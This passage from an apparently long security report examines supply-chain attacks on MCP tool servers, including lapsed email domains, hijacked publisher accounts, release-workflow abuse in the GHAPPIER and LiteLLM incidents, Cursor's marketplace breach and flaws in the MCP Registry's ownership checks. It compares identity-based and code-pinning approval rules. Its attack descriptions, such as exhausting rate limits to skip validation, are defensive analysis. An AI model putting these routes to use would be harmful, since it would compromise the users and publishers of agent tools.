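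The same attack could do more damage per user on a tool server. A local server often needs keys in its environment to work, and the `latest` tag allows new versions to be installed without anyone deciding to upgrade.

### PyPI's checks for expired domains

Python Security's report suggested in 2022 that PyPI could watch for expired email domains, and warned that this would mean more support work. PyPI ran a first bulk check in April 2025, then set up daily checks of its users' email domains using data from Domainr, a domain-status service.

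When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and sends no password resets to them. At that stage, the old owner can still recover the domain and no stranger can have bought it yet. By mid-August 2025, PyPI had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in the first batch. PyPI does not report how many of these at-risk addresses belonged to people with packages that anyone used.

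PyPI requires a second factor for accounts active since the start of 2024, so an attacker who takes over a user's lapsed email domain can no longer get in with a password reset alone. The attacker could still claim to have lost the second factor and ask PyPI to restore access. PyPI may then ask for proof through the user's accounts on other services, which the attacker may be able to supply if those accounts use the same domain. PyPI advises users to add a second email address at a large provider such as Gmail and to protect their accounts on other services.

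The checks do not cover a domain that changes hands before it expires, because PyPI assumes that both parties to such a transfer are cooperating. If Alice sold weather-notes.example and forgot that her PyPI account used an address there, the buyer could receive her password resets without PyPI detecting the change. The checks also protect only PyPI accounts. Clients do not connect to remote tool servers through PyPI, so if a server's domain lapses, a stranger can take it over without triggering the checks.

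### Abandoned servers and quiet ones

Authors who have abandoned their tool servers are the most likely to let a name lapse, but the published rates are a poor guide to how many there are. Guo and colleagues report that 21.9 percent of 8,060 servers had been inactive for over a year, while 40.9 percent had received an update within 90 days. Their study appeared in September 2025, when the protocol was about ten months old, so no server written for it could have been inactive for a year.

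The figure may include older projects that are not tool servers, or it may be based on a date other than that of the last code change. Either way, it is not a reliable abandonment rate. The same study classes more than half of all catalogue entries as invalid or low-value, but these include placeholders and unused copies of other people's work as well as abandoned projects.

Newer data suggest that repositories are more active, but many links are dead. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 2,548 of the 17,190 official registry entries with a GitHub link led to repositories that no longer resolved, while the median repository had changed within about 16 days. A stranger cannot necessarily take over a missing repository. In Li and Gao's sample, only about 15 percent of dead links belonged to account names that appeared to be available.

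A long period without releases does not let a stranger claim a server either. In a message to the protocol's maintainers, wei (2026), the developer of a security scanner, listed six official MCP packages on npm that had gone between 382 and 550 days without a release. They included servers for GitHub, Slack and the database PostgreSQL, and none named its source repository. wei asked whether the maintainers had retired the packages on purpose and, if so, whether they could mark them as outdated on npm. Users of these packages may be running code with unfixed flaws. When ctx was taken over, its author had published nothing for more than seven years, but the attacker got in through the lapsed email domain.

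## How publisher accounts and release systems are stolen

A stranger can also take control while the publisher is still active. Alice may be working on `weather-notes` every day when someone steals her npm password, copies an access token from her build system, or gains write access to her repository. The thief can then publish the next version under her name, and she may not notice until a user complains.

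### Ways to authorise a release

npm and PyPI accept a new version only from someone who can show a right to publish it. Alice can log in with her password and a second factor, such as a hardware key. She can also create a long-lived access token and store it where an automated build can use it. The token works until it expires or she revokes it.

Trusted publishing needs no stored token. Alice tells npm once which repository and which release workflow may publish `weather-notes`. The workflow is a file in the repository with instructions that GitHub Actions follows to build and upload the package. At each release, GitHub confirms to npm which workflow is running. If it matches Alice's setting, npm issues the build a credential that soon expires, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it. But the workflow's identity is now the publishing credential, as Nesbitt points out in *Signing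 and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), so an attacker who controls the workflow can publish.

| How Alice releases | What a thief needs | What the thief can do | How Alice stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and second factor | Both, or a session that is already logged in | Publish, create tokens, add and remove owners | Recover the account, perhaps with npm's help |
| Long-lived token | A copy of the token | Publish every package the token covers | Revoke the token |
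| Trusted publishing | The power to change or misuse the release workflow | Publish through Alice's own build system | Remove the thief's access to the repository and repair the workflow |

### What a provenance attestation records

A registry can sign the files it distributes. The signature lets a user check that a file matches the one the publisher uploaded, which protects against a tampered copy on another server. It does not protect against a thief with a publishing token, because the registry signs the thief's upload just as it signs a genuine one.

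A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository a package came from, the exact commit (a saved state of the code) and the workflow that built it. Projects usually sign attestations through Sigstore, a public signing service. Trusted publishing makes attestations easy to produce because the registry already receives a verified workflow identity with each upload.

Attestations help most against a stolen token. If a thief uploads a version of `weather-notes` from a laptop, that version will normally lack the attestation that Alice's earlier releases carried. Someone who compares the two can see that the new version did not come from her usual build. The comparison does not help if the thief can publish through that build.

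### GHAPPIER

On September 9, 2026, an attacker used the account of a maintainer of `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, a tool server on npm, for 105 minutes. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation of the attack by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker could already change the project's main branch, the version of the code used for releases. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got this access, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine.

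The attacker edited three lines so that any change to the main branch would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. A fault in the first malicious version, 0.2.20, broke installation. The next, 0.2.21, worked and was the latest version on npm for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

Version 0.2.21 contained GHAPPIER, a loader (a small program that fetches and starts other malware). The loader was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. It began a four-stage chain that ended in a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine and deleted its own file while running.

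The loader ran only when the tool server started, so people who installed the version from npm without starting it were not affected. Clients that use `npx` get almost no protection from this, because `npx` downloads the server and starts it in one step.

GitHub Actions built the malicious version through trusted publishing, and the package's attestation was valid. CloudSEK notes that provenance shows where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest. The attestation correctly showed that the package came from the project's own repository, at a particular commit, through the project's own release workflow. It did not prove that the maintainer had written or approved the commit, that the code was safe, or that the workflow was still the one the maintainer had set up.

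A user who had approved the server a month earlier would have found the same package name, publisher and repository, and the package would have passed npm's signature check. The code and commit were new, but that is true of every legitimate release. A client that required new approval only when the publisher changed would have started version 0.2.21 without prompting the user.

The attestation was still useful afterwards because it remains in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit. When CloudSEK published its report on September 20, neither the maintainer nor the two vulnerability databases CloudSEK checked had warned users. The servers used in every stage of the attack were still responding five days after the package was withdrawn.

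CloudSEK found traces of GHAPPIER in at least 65 public repositories belonging to 22 accounts, but no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation. It connected the malware to PolinRider, a campaign known for stealing developers' credentials. Credential theft is also the most likely explanation for the hijacked account. Other researchers attribute PolinRider to North Korea, but CloudSEK's one independent check did not confirm this.

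### Other ways into the release workflow

Sometimes an attacker can publish through a release workflow without stealing any npm credentials. The release workflow for `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, a web development tool downloaded about 671,000 times a month, responded to GitHub comments without checking who wrote them. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes how, on August 28, 2026, an outsider proposed a change, requested a release in a comment, and got the workflow to run their code with permission to publish. The attacker published ten malicious versions this way. According to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, the compromised release also had valid provenance.

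A stranger who registers an abandoned GitHub name normally gets no publishing rights with it, but trusted publishing also created an exception. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone who claimed certain abandoned repository names could publish to more than 1,500 npm packages. They needed no stored secret because npm accepted the repository's identity instead. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has shipped fixes.

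In October 2026, npm also began to expire new trusted-publishing settings unless a release succeeds within 48 hours of the setting's creation (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). The limit removes unused permissions, including any that an intruder might add to an account and save for later. It would not have helped the users of `dforge-mcp`, because that package's trusted-publishing setting was in regular use.

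Some maintainers publish their credentials by accident. The catalogue mcp.so lets developers post an example configuration for their server and offers a template based on GitHub's own tool server, which needs a GitHub token. Li and Gao found that some developers of unrelated servers had misunderstood the template and pasted in their own tokens, where any visitor could copy them. They found 9 GitHub tokens in 5,659 published configurations, and 5 still worked in July 2025.

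That is only about one configuration in 630, but a maintainer's token can put every user of a server at risk. Li and Gao used a harmless request for user information to confirm that the five tokens were valid, but this did not show whether each one could change code. They note that such tokens can give write access to the owner's public repositories. If a repository releases its package automatically, as the one for `dforge-mcp` did, write access may be enough to publish.

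### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use more than 100 AI model services, and it can also manage agents' access to tool servers. Many organisations run it as a gateway that stores their keys for these services. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026, by different routes.

In March, the attackers used a PyPI publishing token that they had stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM depended on. The releases may have exposed the credentials of 2,500 organisations, according to Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). LiteLLM then announced a new release system with a separate release repository and trusted publishing, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the second attack. In October, the attacker used that official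 system.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account. On May 27, a configuration file containing the master key to an internal agent platform went into a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

The attacker used it on October 10. To let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub, the platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed the second-factor check, so it does not ask for the second factor again, even before sensitive changes. The token gave the attacker owner-level access to every repository, which they used to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

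LiteLLM's release repository had strict approval rules, and the attacker at first failed to get a change accepted. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pointed the release system at a malicious repository. Normally, one engineer had to start a release and a special account, tied to a device in the office, had to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could release quickly, which let the attacker start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

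The malicious version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. The company noticed within about 80 minutes, shortly before 13:00, and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. The intruder had already been inside the company's GitHub organisation for 11 days. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, Zanki (2026) found evidence of this earlier access by tracing the workflows that the attacker had used to collect secrets.

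Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the cloud security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads. Many of these probably came from automated builds, but build machines often hold valuable credentials too. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud logins. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

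PyTorchKR says the people at risk were those who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during the attack without specifying a version, and those who ran certain container images, including ones labeled `latest` and `main-stable`. These labels work like the `latest` tag in a tool server's entry.

### How one theft leads to another

Many users of developer tools also publish packages, so a malicious package that collects their passwords and tokens may give the attacker control of their packages too. The malware in the `@7nohe` package automated this by collecting cloud credentials and republishing itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, Ruby's package registry. In another attack that summer, attackers used a single compromised GitHub account to spread credential-stealing malware across hundreds of packages, according to *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026).

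Software that developers add to agents is a natural target because it often runs on machines with many credentials. MemTensor publishes MemOS, an open-source framework that gives AI agents a memory. On September 23, 2026, Zanki reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers had compromised two MemOS packages: an npm plugin for the agent OpenClaw and the `MemoryOS` package on PyPI. Both packages installed programs that sent developers' secrets to the attackers.

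npm and PyPI use separate accounts. The attackers must have had publishing rights for both, or control of something that releases to both, such as a shared repository or build system. In either case, a user who approved MemTensor as a publisher would have had the same false assurance on both registries.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

An attacker can also break into the store instead of the publisher's systems. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* reports at most 5,000 affected users. The copy was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, and Cursor removed it as soon as it was detected.

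Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI services company, and that Fireworks had exposed. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) explains that the key gave read-only access to old records from Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Some of the records contained working credentials, which the attacker used to enter more of Cursor's systems.

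Cursor said that in the last step, the attacker used another stolen credential to place the malicious copies directly on the cache, the storage from which the marketplace delivers extensions (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The attacker did not need to publish anything through Anthropic's account.

The extension collected details about the user's machine and tried to set up a permanent back door for remote login. The back door failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights and the attacker's code contained errors. The extension still sent the details to the attacker and added the attacker's login key. Cursor shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and found no other altered extensions.

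Cursor found no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected, but users received the malicious version under Anthropic's name, as release 2.1.313 of an extension that many had presumably installed long before. Stronger protection for Anthropic's publishing account would not have helped these users, because the attacker replaced the files after Anthropic published them.

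## The case for tying approval to the publisher's identity

Most users cannot judge a tool server's code, but they can form an opinion of the person or company behind it. On the identity view, users approve a server because they trust its publisher, so the approval should end when the publisher changes. If Alice hands her `weather-notes` server to Bob, or a stranger registers her old account name, the client should ask the user for approval again before it runs anything new.

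### Why a new publisher should need a new approval

Approving a tool server gives its publisher access. A user who lets `weather-notes` write to a notes folder has decided to trust Alice with that folder, including in versions she has not written yet. Bob may be a better programmer than Alice, but if he takes over the server, he gets her access without anyone having considered whether to trust him.

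Publishers also change much less often than code. Unity MCP has changed owners twice in its history, but had more than two releases within a few months. Tying approval to the publisher therefore means fewer prompts, which matters because people stop reading frequent ones. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, includes approval fatigue, in which attackers hide a dangerous request among routine ones that users have learned to approve. Users are probably more likely to notice a prompt about a new publisher if they haven't seen one for a year.

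The rule also lets security fixes through. If Alice fixes a flaw, her users get the fix the next time they start the server, without an approval prompt that they might put off.

Tying approval to the publisher's identity does not stop every attack. In the GHAPPIER attack, the thief published through the maintainer's own account and build system, and the publisher of postmark-mcp turned hostile without any change of identity. The rule applies when the power to publish passes to someone who cannot prove that they are the old publisher, as happens with reclaimed accounts, lapsed domains and most open transfers.

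### The rule step by step

The client has to record something that stays with the publisher. A name does not, because a stranger can register it later. GitHub gives each account and repository a permanent number in addition to its name. A participant in *Child Thread* (2026), a forum discussion about Rust's package registry, crates.io, recommends caution with names because the accounts behind some crates.io logins have already changed, while GitHub's account numbers remain unambiguous.

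A cryptographic key would work too. Alice signs each release with a private key that only she holds, and clients check the signature with the matching public key.

| What the client recorded | Alice renames her account | A stranger takes her old name and recreates the repository | Alice transfers the repository to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | Differs | Matches | Differs |
| Account number | Matches | Differs | Differs |
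| Repository number | Matches | Differs | Matches |
| Signing key | Matches | Differs | Differs, unless Alice gives Bob her key |

A client that records account names would prompt for approval needlessly after the rename and fail to prompt when the stranger takes the old name. A client that records the repository number would miss the transfer to Bob, because a repository keeps its number when it moves. Recording the account number works in all three cases, and so does recording the key if Alice keeps it to herself.

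With one of those two identifiers, the rule is short:

```
When the user approves a server:
    saved = the publisher's account number or public key

Before each update or new connection:
    current = the publisher's account number or public key
    if nobody can prove that current is genuine:
        refuse
    else if current equals saved:
        continue without asking
    else if saved has signed a handover to current:
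        saved = current, and continue
    else:
        stop, and ask the user about the new publisher
```

A publisher identified by a key can prove with a signature that it holds the key, but if the identifier is an account number, GitHub or a registry has to confirm who logged in. For a local server, the identity check must come before `npx` starts the new version, because otherwise malicious code could run before the user sees a prompt.

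The handover step is the hardest to justify. Alice may sign a new key because her old laptop is failing, which gives her users no reason to care, or she may sign a key that belongs to Bob. The two signatures look the same to the client. If it accepts both silently, Bob inherits an approval meant for Alice, which the rule was supposed to prevent. Dominic Tarr would presumably have signed such a handover for right9ctrl, since he gave away event-stream willingly.

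A stricter version would make Alice state whether she is replacing her own key or transferring the server to Bob. The client would accept a replacement key without asking users, but would ask them to approve a transfer. Alice could lie about which it was, but the false statement would carry her signature. A thief with her key could also sign a change to their own key. If the client notified Alice and waited a few days before accepting a change, she would have a chance to object.

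### Android's rule for app updates

Android phones have long applied a similar rule. A developer signs an app with a key, and the phone installs an update only if it is signed with the same key. If the keys differ, the user can install the other version only after removing the old one, which normally deletes the app's data.

The developer creates the key, and no authority has to confirm the developer's name. The phone therefore can't verify who wrote the app, only that the update was signed with the same key as before. Since Android 9, released in 2018, an app can carry a chain of signatures in which each old key approves the next, so a developer can replace a key without losing users.

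Android's signing-key check has worked across millions of apps, even though most users have never heard of signing keys. MCP clients could apply a gentler version to tool servers by asking the user about a mismatch instead of refusing the update. But Android can enforce its rule in the operating system, whereas each MCP client would have to add the check itself. An Android phone also always has a file to check. The client of a remote server has only an address, so the server would have to prove its publisher's identity when the client connects.

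Android's signing-key check offers little protection when an app is sold. Google Play can move the listing to the buyer's account while the app keeps its signing key. Phones then accept the buyer's updates as they accepted the seller's.

### Signed definitions for tool servers

*ETDI*, or Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), is the best-known proposal for bringing signatures to tool servers. The provider signs each tool's definition, which contains its name, description, input schema, version number and required permissions. The client gets the provider's public key from the AI application, a trusted registry of keys or a certificate system. It checks the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.

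At the first approval, the client saves the tool's ID, version and permissions. It also saves a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the definition's contents. The client asks for approval again if the version is newer, or if the contents have changed under the same version number. If the version is older, the client follows its policy.

ETDI requires approval for every new version, so it prompts users more often than the identity rule does, but it can miss a change of publisher. The saved approval does not include the provider's key, and the client receives that key again for each check. Suppose the key registry replaces Alice's key with Bob's, and Bob signs her definition without changing it. The signature is valid and the version and hash match, so the client continues without prompting the user. If Bob then releases a new version, the prompt in the published pseudo-code shows the tool's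 ID and version number but not the publisher. Saving a fingerprint of the provider's key with the approval would let the client detect the change.

ETDI also signs a tool's definition, which is separate from the program behind it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading financial documents while still reporting version 1.0. They suggest adding a hash of the formal description of the requests the tool's backend accepts. The hash would reveal a change to that description, but an operator could add the uploads without changing either the description or the signed definition.

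In a second form of ETDI, an identity provider vouches for the tool through OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The provider issues a signed token that names the tool and its version, and can revoke the token after a theft. Clients accept tokens only from providers they trust. This form helps publishers who would struggle to protect a private key, but their identity then depends on an account, and attackers exploit account recovery procedures.

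A modified version of the protocol's Python toolkit shows that ETDI can be built. The claim that it stops attacks rests on analysis, not on trials with users or attackers. Bhatt and colleagues say that managing keys and designing approval prompts people will tolerate are still unsolved problems.

Shen and colleagues recommend that registries store a certificate or public key for each server, and that clients check it before connecting. The threats they consider include a hijacked maintainer account and a lapsed domain that an attacker buys. Whether their advice would stop the domain buyer depends on who can replace the stored key. If the registry accepts a new key from whoever holds the domain, the buyer can register one. The client therefore needs its own copy of the key from the day of the approval.

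Another suggestion is for clients to remember the certificates of trusted servers. Ordinary web certificates are a poor choice for this because they expire within months and a renewal often brings a new key, so users would see warnings for harmless renewals. A separate key for the publisher could stay the same for years.

### How the MCP Registry checks a publisher

The MCP Registry is the most obvious place to record publisher identities, because it already checks who is publishing. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, only the legitimate owner of an account or domain can publish under its namespace. However, the registry's checks establish only who holds the account or domain at the time of login.

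To publish in the MCP Registry under a company's GitHub namespace, a user must be an owner of the company's GitHub organisation. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the company's listings. Under the stricter rule, owners have to publish through GitHub Actions or with a personal access token, because the standard interactive login can't read a user's role.

That token needs no access to any repository, and it works for Alice's personal namespace even if it lacks permission to read her role in an organisation. So a thief who finds a GitHub token that cannot change her code may still be able to publish a listing in her name. This could apply to the working tokens that Li and Gao found in public configurations.

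A publisher who prefers to log in with a domain name creates a key pair and puts the public key in the domain's settings or in a file on its website. The publisher signs the login with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. This proves only that the publisher controls the domain today. The instructions for replacing the key don't require a signature from the old one, so somebody who buys weather-notes.example can publish a new key and log in.

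The old key can also remain valid after the sale. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's settings. If the buyer copies Alice's settings without removing her key, Alice can keep publishing under the domain she sold.

A GitHub login gives a publisher permission to publish for five minutes, according to GitHub's *MCP Registry* (2026), a security advisory that quotes the registry's code. Someone who loses an account or leaves an organisation therefore soon loses the ability to publish, though their existing listings stay up.

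The registry makes a second check on packages. Under the MCP Registry's packaging rules, a container image, for example, must carry a label that matches the server's registered name. Remote servers get no comparable check. According to its documentation on remote servers, the registry does not verify that a publisher controls the endpoint, whichever login the publisher uses. Several publishers can list the same endpoint without the operator's permission.

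A thief who controls the `io.github.alice` namespace can avoid the package check by listing a remote server at their own address instead of publishing a package with a matching label. The registry does not require proof that Alice is connected to that server.

### Checks that the registry planned or dropped

The MCP Registry's developers had considered most of these problems before its launch in September 2025. An early FAQ described daily checks of domain ownership "to catch domain transfers". If a check failed, the registry would block new versions and show warnings on existing ones. It would also track each GitHub repository by its permanent ID and update the listing when the repository moved.

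These daily checks probably never ran. The same list mixed plans with finished features, and described one set of protections as things the registry "implements (or is slated to soon implement)". The change list for the MCP Registry's first release goes back to the start of the project, and it includes the two kinds of domain login but not daily checks.

MCP Registry's *Repository References in server.json*, an early part of the specification, explained that a repository's ID number stays the same when the repository is renamed but changes when somebody deletes and recreates it. A registry could use this to detect a "resurrection" attack, in which a stranger recreates a deleted repository. The number in a listing had to match the repository at the listed address. Before the first release, the developers removed the requirement to supply a number.

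The first release of the MCP Registry also compared the addresses in a listing with the publisher's namespace, which is the restriction StackOne described, and rejected remote addresses that another listing already used. Version 1.3.9 removed the namespace comparison in November 2025, so a server named after example.com can now have its endpoint on any domain. The registry has also dropped the rule against duplicate addresses.

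The looser rule helps publishers who rent space at a hosting company's address. But users can no longer assume that the name and the endpoint belong to the same party. The documentation advises publishers with their own domain to use it for both, so users can see that they match.

In July 2026, the MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* did not mention daily checks, repository numbers or transfers. The login instructions from late November 2026 describe only checks made when a publisher logs in.

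Daily domain checks would have helped with lapsed domains, which usually stop working for weeks before a stranger can buy them. The check would fail during those weeks, and the registry could warn people. The check would pass again once the buyer published a new key, so the warning would have to stay up until someone had looked into the change. In an open sale, the domain might never stop working and the buyer could leave Alice's public key in place, in which case the daily check would find nothing wrong.

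The registry's plan to track repository numbers would not have prompted users to renew their approval either. When a repository moved, the registry intended to correct the address in the listing. Users of Unity MCP would have received an updated link to Coplay without being asked whether they trusted it.

### Whether a reused GitHub name inherits the namespace

The code quoted in two security advisories from May 2026 indicates that a stranger who registers Alice's old GitHub name also gets her namespace. In the ordinary login, the registry takes the account name from GitHub and grants permission for everything under `io.github.` followed by that name. For publishing through GitHub Actions, it uses the repository owner's name, according to the second advisory (GitHub, 2026). The registry doesn't use the account's permanent number in either case.

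Neither advisory is about reused names or describes a test with one. The developers may have since added a check, but the instructions from November 2026 still define the namespace by the account name alone.

GitHub's retirement rule does not help here, because it protects only repository names, while the registry grants permission for the whole namespace. The stranger only has to wait until the account name is free.

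The stranger could then publish a new version of `io.github.alice/weather-notes`. The registry does not let anyone edit a published version, so Alice's earlier records would survive, but the stranger's would be the newest. As with any stolen namespace, the people at risk would be newcomers, because a catalogue that copies the newest record would send them to the stranger's package or endpoint under the name Alice had used.

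The problem looks simple to fix. GitHub supplies an account's permanent number at login and in the identity statements it issues to workflows. The registry could save this number when an account first publishes, then refuse any login under the same name with a different number until somebody has reviewed it. Publishers would not have to do anything. If the registry included the number in its records, catalogues and clients could also save it and compare it themselves.

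### Flaws in the ownership checks

By the end of May 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) listed four flaws from that year in the registry's software, two of which weakened its ownership checks.

The first concerned container images. The registry read an image's label from a store such as Docker Hub, which allowed each internet address 100 anonymous requests every six hours. When Docker Hub refused a request over this limit, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing. The reason given in a code comment was "we prioritize UX over strict validation during high traffic".

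An attacker could use up the limit on purpose by submitting 100 listings for images that lack the right label, which would take about 33 seconds at three requests a second. The registry would reject each listing, but only after using a request on it. The attacker could then list a reputable company's image under their own namespace, even though the image lacks the right label. The same failure could happen by accident on a busy day.

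Ryan Vonbrubeck, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it on a local copy of the software, not on the live registry. He rated its severity medium, but the registry's maintainer settled on low, 3.5 out of 10, because the attacker could publish only in their own namespace and users would still receive the company's genuine image. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, had no separate score in mid-May. Version 1.7.9 fixed the flaw.

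The low rating fits the immediate harm, but an attacker could use the genuine image to win approvals and then point a later version of the listing at a malicious image. The publisher would be the same, so the identity rule would not trigger a new approval prompt.

The second flaw could have put a stranger in control of an existing namespace. When a workflow publishes a server, GitHub gives the workflow a signed statement that identifies the repository owner and names the intended recipient. Every copy of the registry's software used the same recipient name, `mcp-registry`, including private copies run by other organisations. If Alice's workflow published to one of those copies, its operator could forward her statement to the official registry before it expired. The official registry would then give the operator permission to publish under `io.github.alice`.

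This attack worked only if the victim used GitHub Actions to publish to a second registry that was hostile or compromised. GitHub rated the vulnerability low severity, at 2.1, and version 1.7.6 fixed it.

Of the remaining two flaws, one let an attacker trick the web-based domain check into contacting private network addresses, and the other let a publisher put a malicious script into the registry's catalogue page. Neither let anyone claim another publisher's name.

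The low scores are little guide to the risk from reused account names, which the registry allows by design and which have no advisory of their own. Reuse probably matters more to the security of an approval than either ownership flaw, because anyone can register a freed name and no software fix is planned to prevent this.

### When the key is sold with the project

An obvious objection to the identity rule is that a buyer can ask for the key. Alice could sell her private key, or her whole GitHub account, together with `weather-notes`. The identifier would stay the same, so the client would give no warning. Storing the key in a hardware device doesn't prevent this, since she could mail the device to the buyer.

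For private sales, the objection is correct. The rule detects a change of key or account, and a seller who wants to hide the sale can hand over the existing ones. But a stranger who buys a lapsed domain or registers a deleted name doesn't have the previous owner's help. The attacker who took over ctx had only the author's email domain, which would not have given them a signing key kept on the author's computer.

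Honest sellers also have reasons not to hand over a personal account. Alice's GitHub account may hold her other projects, her private messages and her access to an employer's code. Justin Barnett kept his account and transferred only one repository to Coplay, which changed the repository's owner ID. A client that had recorded the old ID could have prompted users about the new owner.

The sale of a whole company is harder to detect. When Ramen bought Coplay, Unity MCP stayed in the same GitHub account, and Coplay's staff could have kept using the same key. Comparing numbers or keys would not have revealed the change. Users could learn of it only from an announcement, or from a registry that required publishers to report new owners.

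A large firm arguably remains the same publisher when its shareholders change, because its staff and policies carry on. That argument is less convincing for a one-person company that someone buys to gain its users. Under the identity rule, people have to judge which changes matter, because the software receives the same key in both cases.

### Publishers without a durable identity

Another objection is that many tool servers come from hobbyists who have no company, domain or experience managing keys. If approval depended on verified identity, users might be left with only servers from large firms.

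However, the rule only requires a publisher to remain recognisable, not to verify their name. Self-generated keys are enough to recognise a publisher, as they are on Android. Alice could use a pseudonym for ten years and still prove at each release that she was the same person. She could also be identified by her GitHub account number, which is free and which she already has.

Losing the identifier is a more serious problem. If Alice's only copy of her key is on a stolen laptop, she cannot sign a handover to a new key. Her next release looks like a stranger's, so every user gets a prompt. This is inconvenient, but milder than what used to happen on Android, where developers who lost their key could no longer update their app. Google now holds the signing keys for most newer apps in its store, which removes that danger but makes developers dependent on their Google accounts.

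Tool-server publishers face the same choice. A key that Alice keeps herself protects her users even if someone takes over her email domain, but she can lose the key. An account at GitHub or an identity provider is easier for her to recover, but also easier for a thief who can impersonate her to take over. For a hobbyist, the account is probably the better choice if the client records the account's ID number and the recovery process does not depend on a domain that may lapse.

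Some projects will have nobody left to sign because all their core developers have left. Under the identity rule, a newcomer who revives one would have to win each user's approval again. The prompt gives users little basis for deciding, because the client can report that the publisher is new but cannot distinguish a rescuer from an attacker.

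## The case for tying approval to exact code and endpoints

A publisher's identity only helps a user guess what the next release will do. The harm comes from the code, and the client can control which code a local server runs. On the exact-content view, an approval should therefore cover one version of `weather-notes` and end when the code changes, whether the next version comes from Alice, Bob or a thief.

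This rule works in some cases where the identity rule fails. In the GHAPPIER attack, the thief published through the right account and repository, and the malicious package had a valid attestation. A client that ran only the version its user had approved a month earlier would not have started the malicious package. The rule also means nobody has to decide whether a company with new owners is still the same publisher. Under this rule, users would have had to approve the usage reporting that Coplay added to Unity MCP because the code was new, regardless of the sale.

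Some companies already recommend or use this rule. Bishop Fox, a security testing firm, advises organisations to review a community package before adopting it, pin it, and review it again before changing the pinned version. Docker pins each server in its MCP catalogue to one commit. Newer commits become proposed changes, which two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, check for risky code before a person makes the final decision.

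### What the client compares

For a local server, the client needs a hash of everything it is about to run:

```
When the user approves a server:
    saved = the exact command, plus a hash of the server's files
            and of every package they use

Before each start:
    current = the same, computed from what is about to run
    if current equals saved:
        start without asking
    else:
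        keep running the old copy, and offer the new one for review
```

Unlike the identity rule, this one doesn't have to stop the server when something changes, because the approved copy is still on the machine.

A hash of the tool definitions alone would not be enough. Shen and colleagues' catalogue of threats includes an update that adds a back door while the tools look the same to the client.

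On npm, a version number can partly replace the hash, because nobody can publish different files under a number that a package has already used. Git tags and container labels are less reliable, since their owner can point them at new code. The client must also check that the files it received match the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let a repository's owner replace a pinned plugin with malicious code.

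The MCP Registry provides some of the necessary information. According to Model Context Protocol, it rejects version entries that look like ranges. It requires a hash for MCPB bundles, which pack a tool server into one file, but does not check the hash, so the hash protects only users whose clients check it.

### postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets and invoices. In 2025 its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing a Postmark tool server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. Another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm as `postmark-mcp`, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025).

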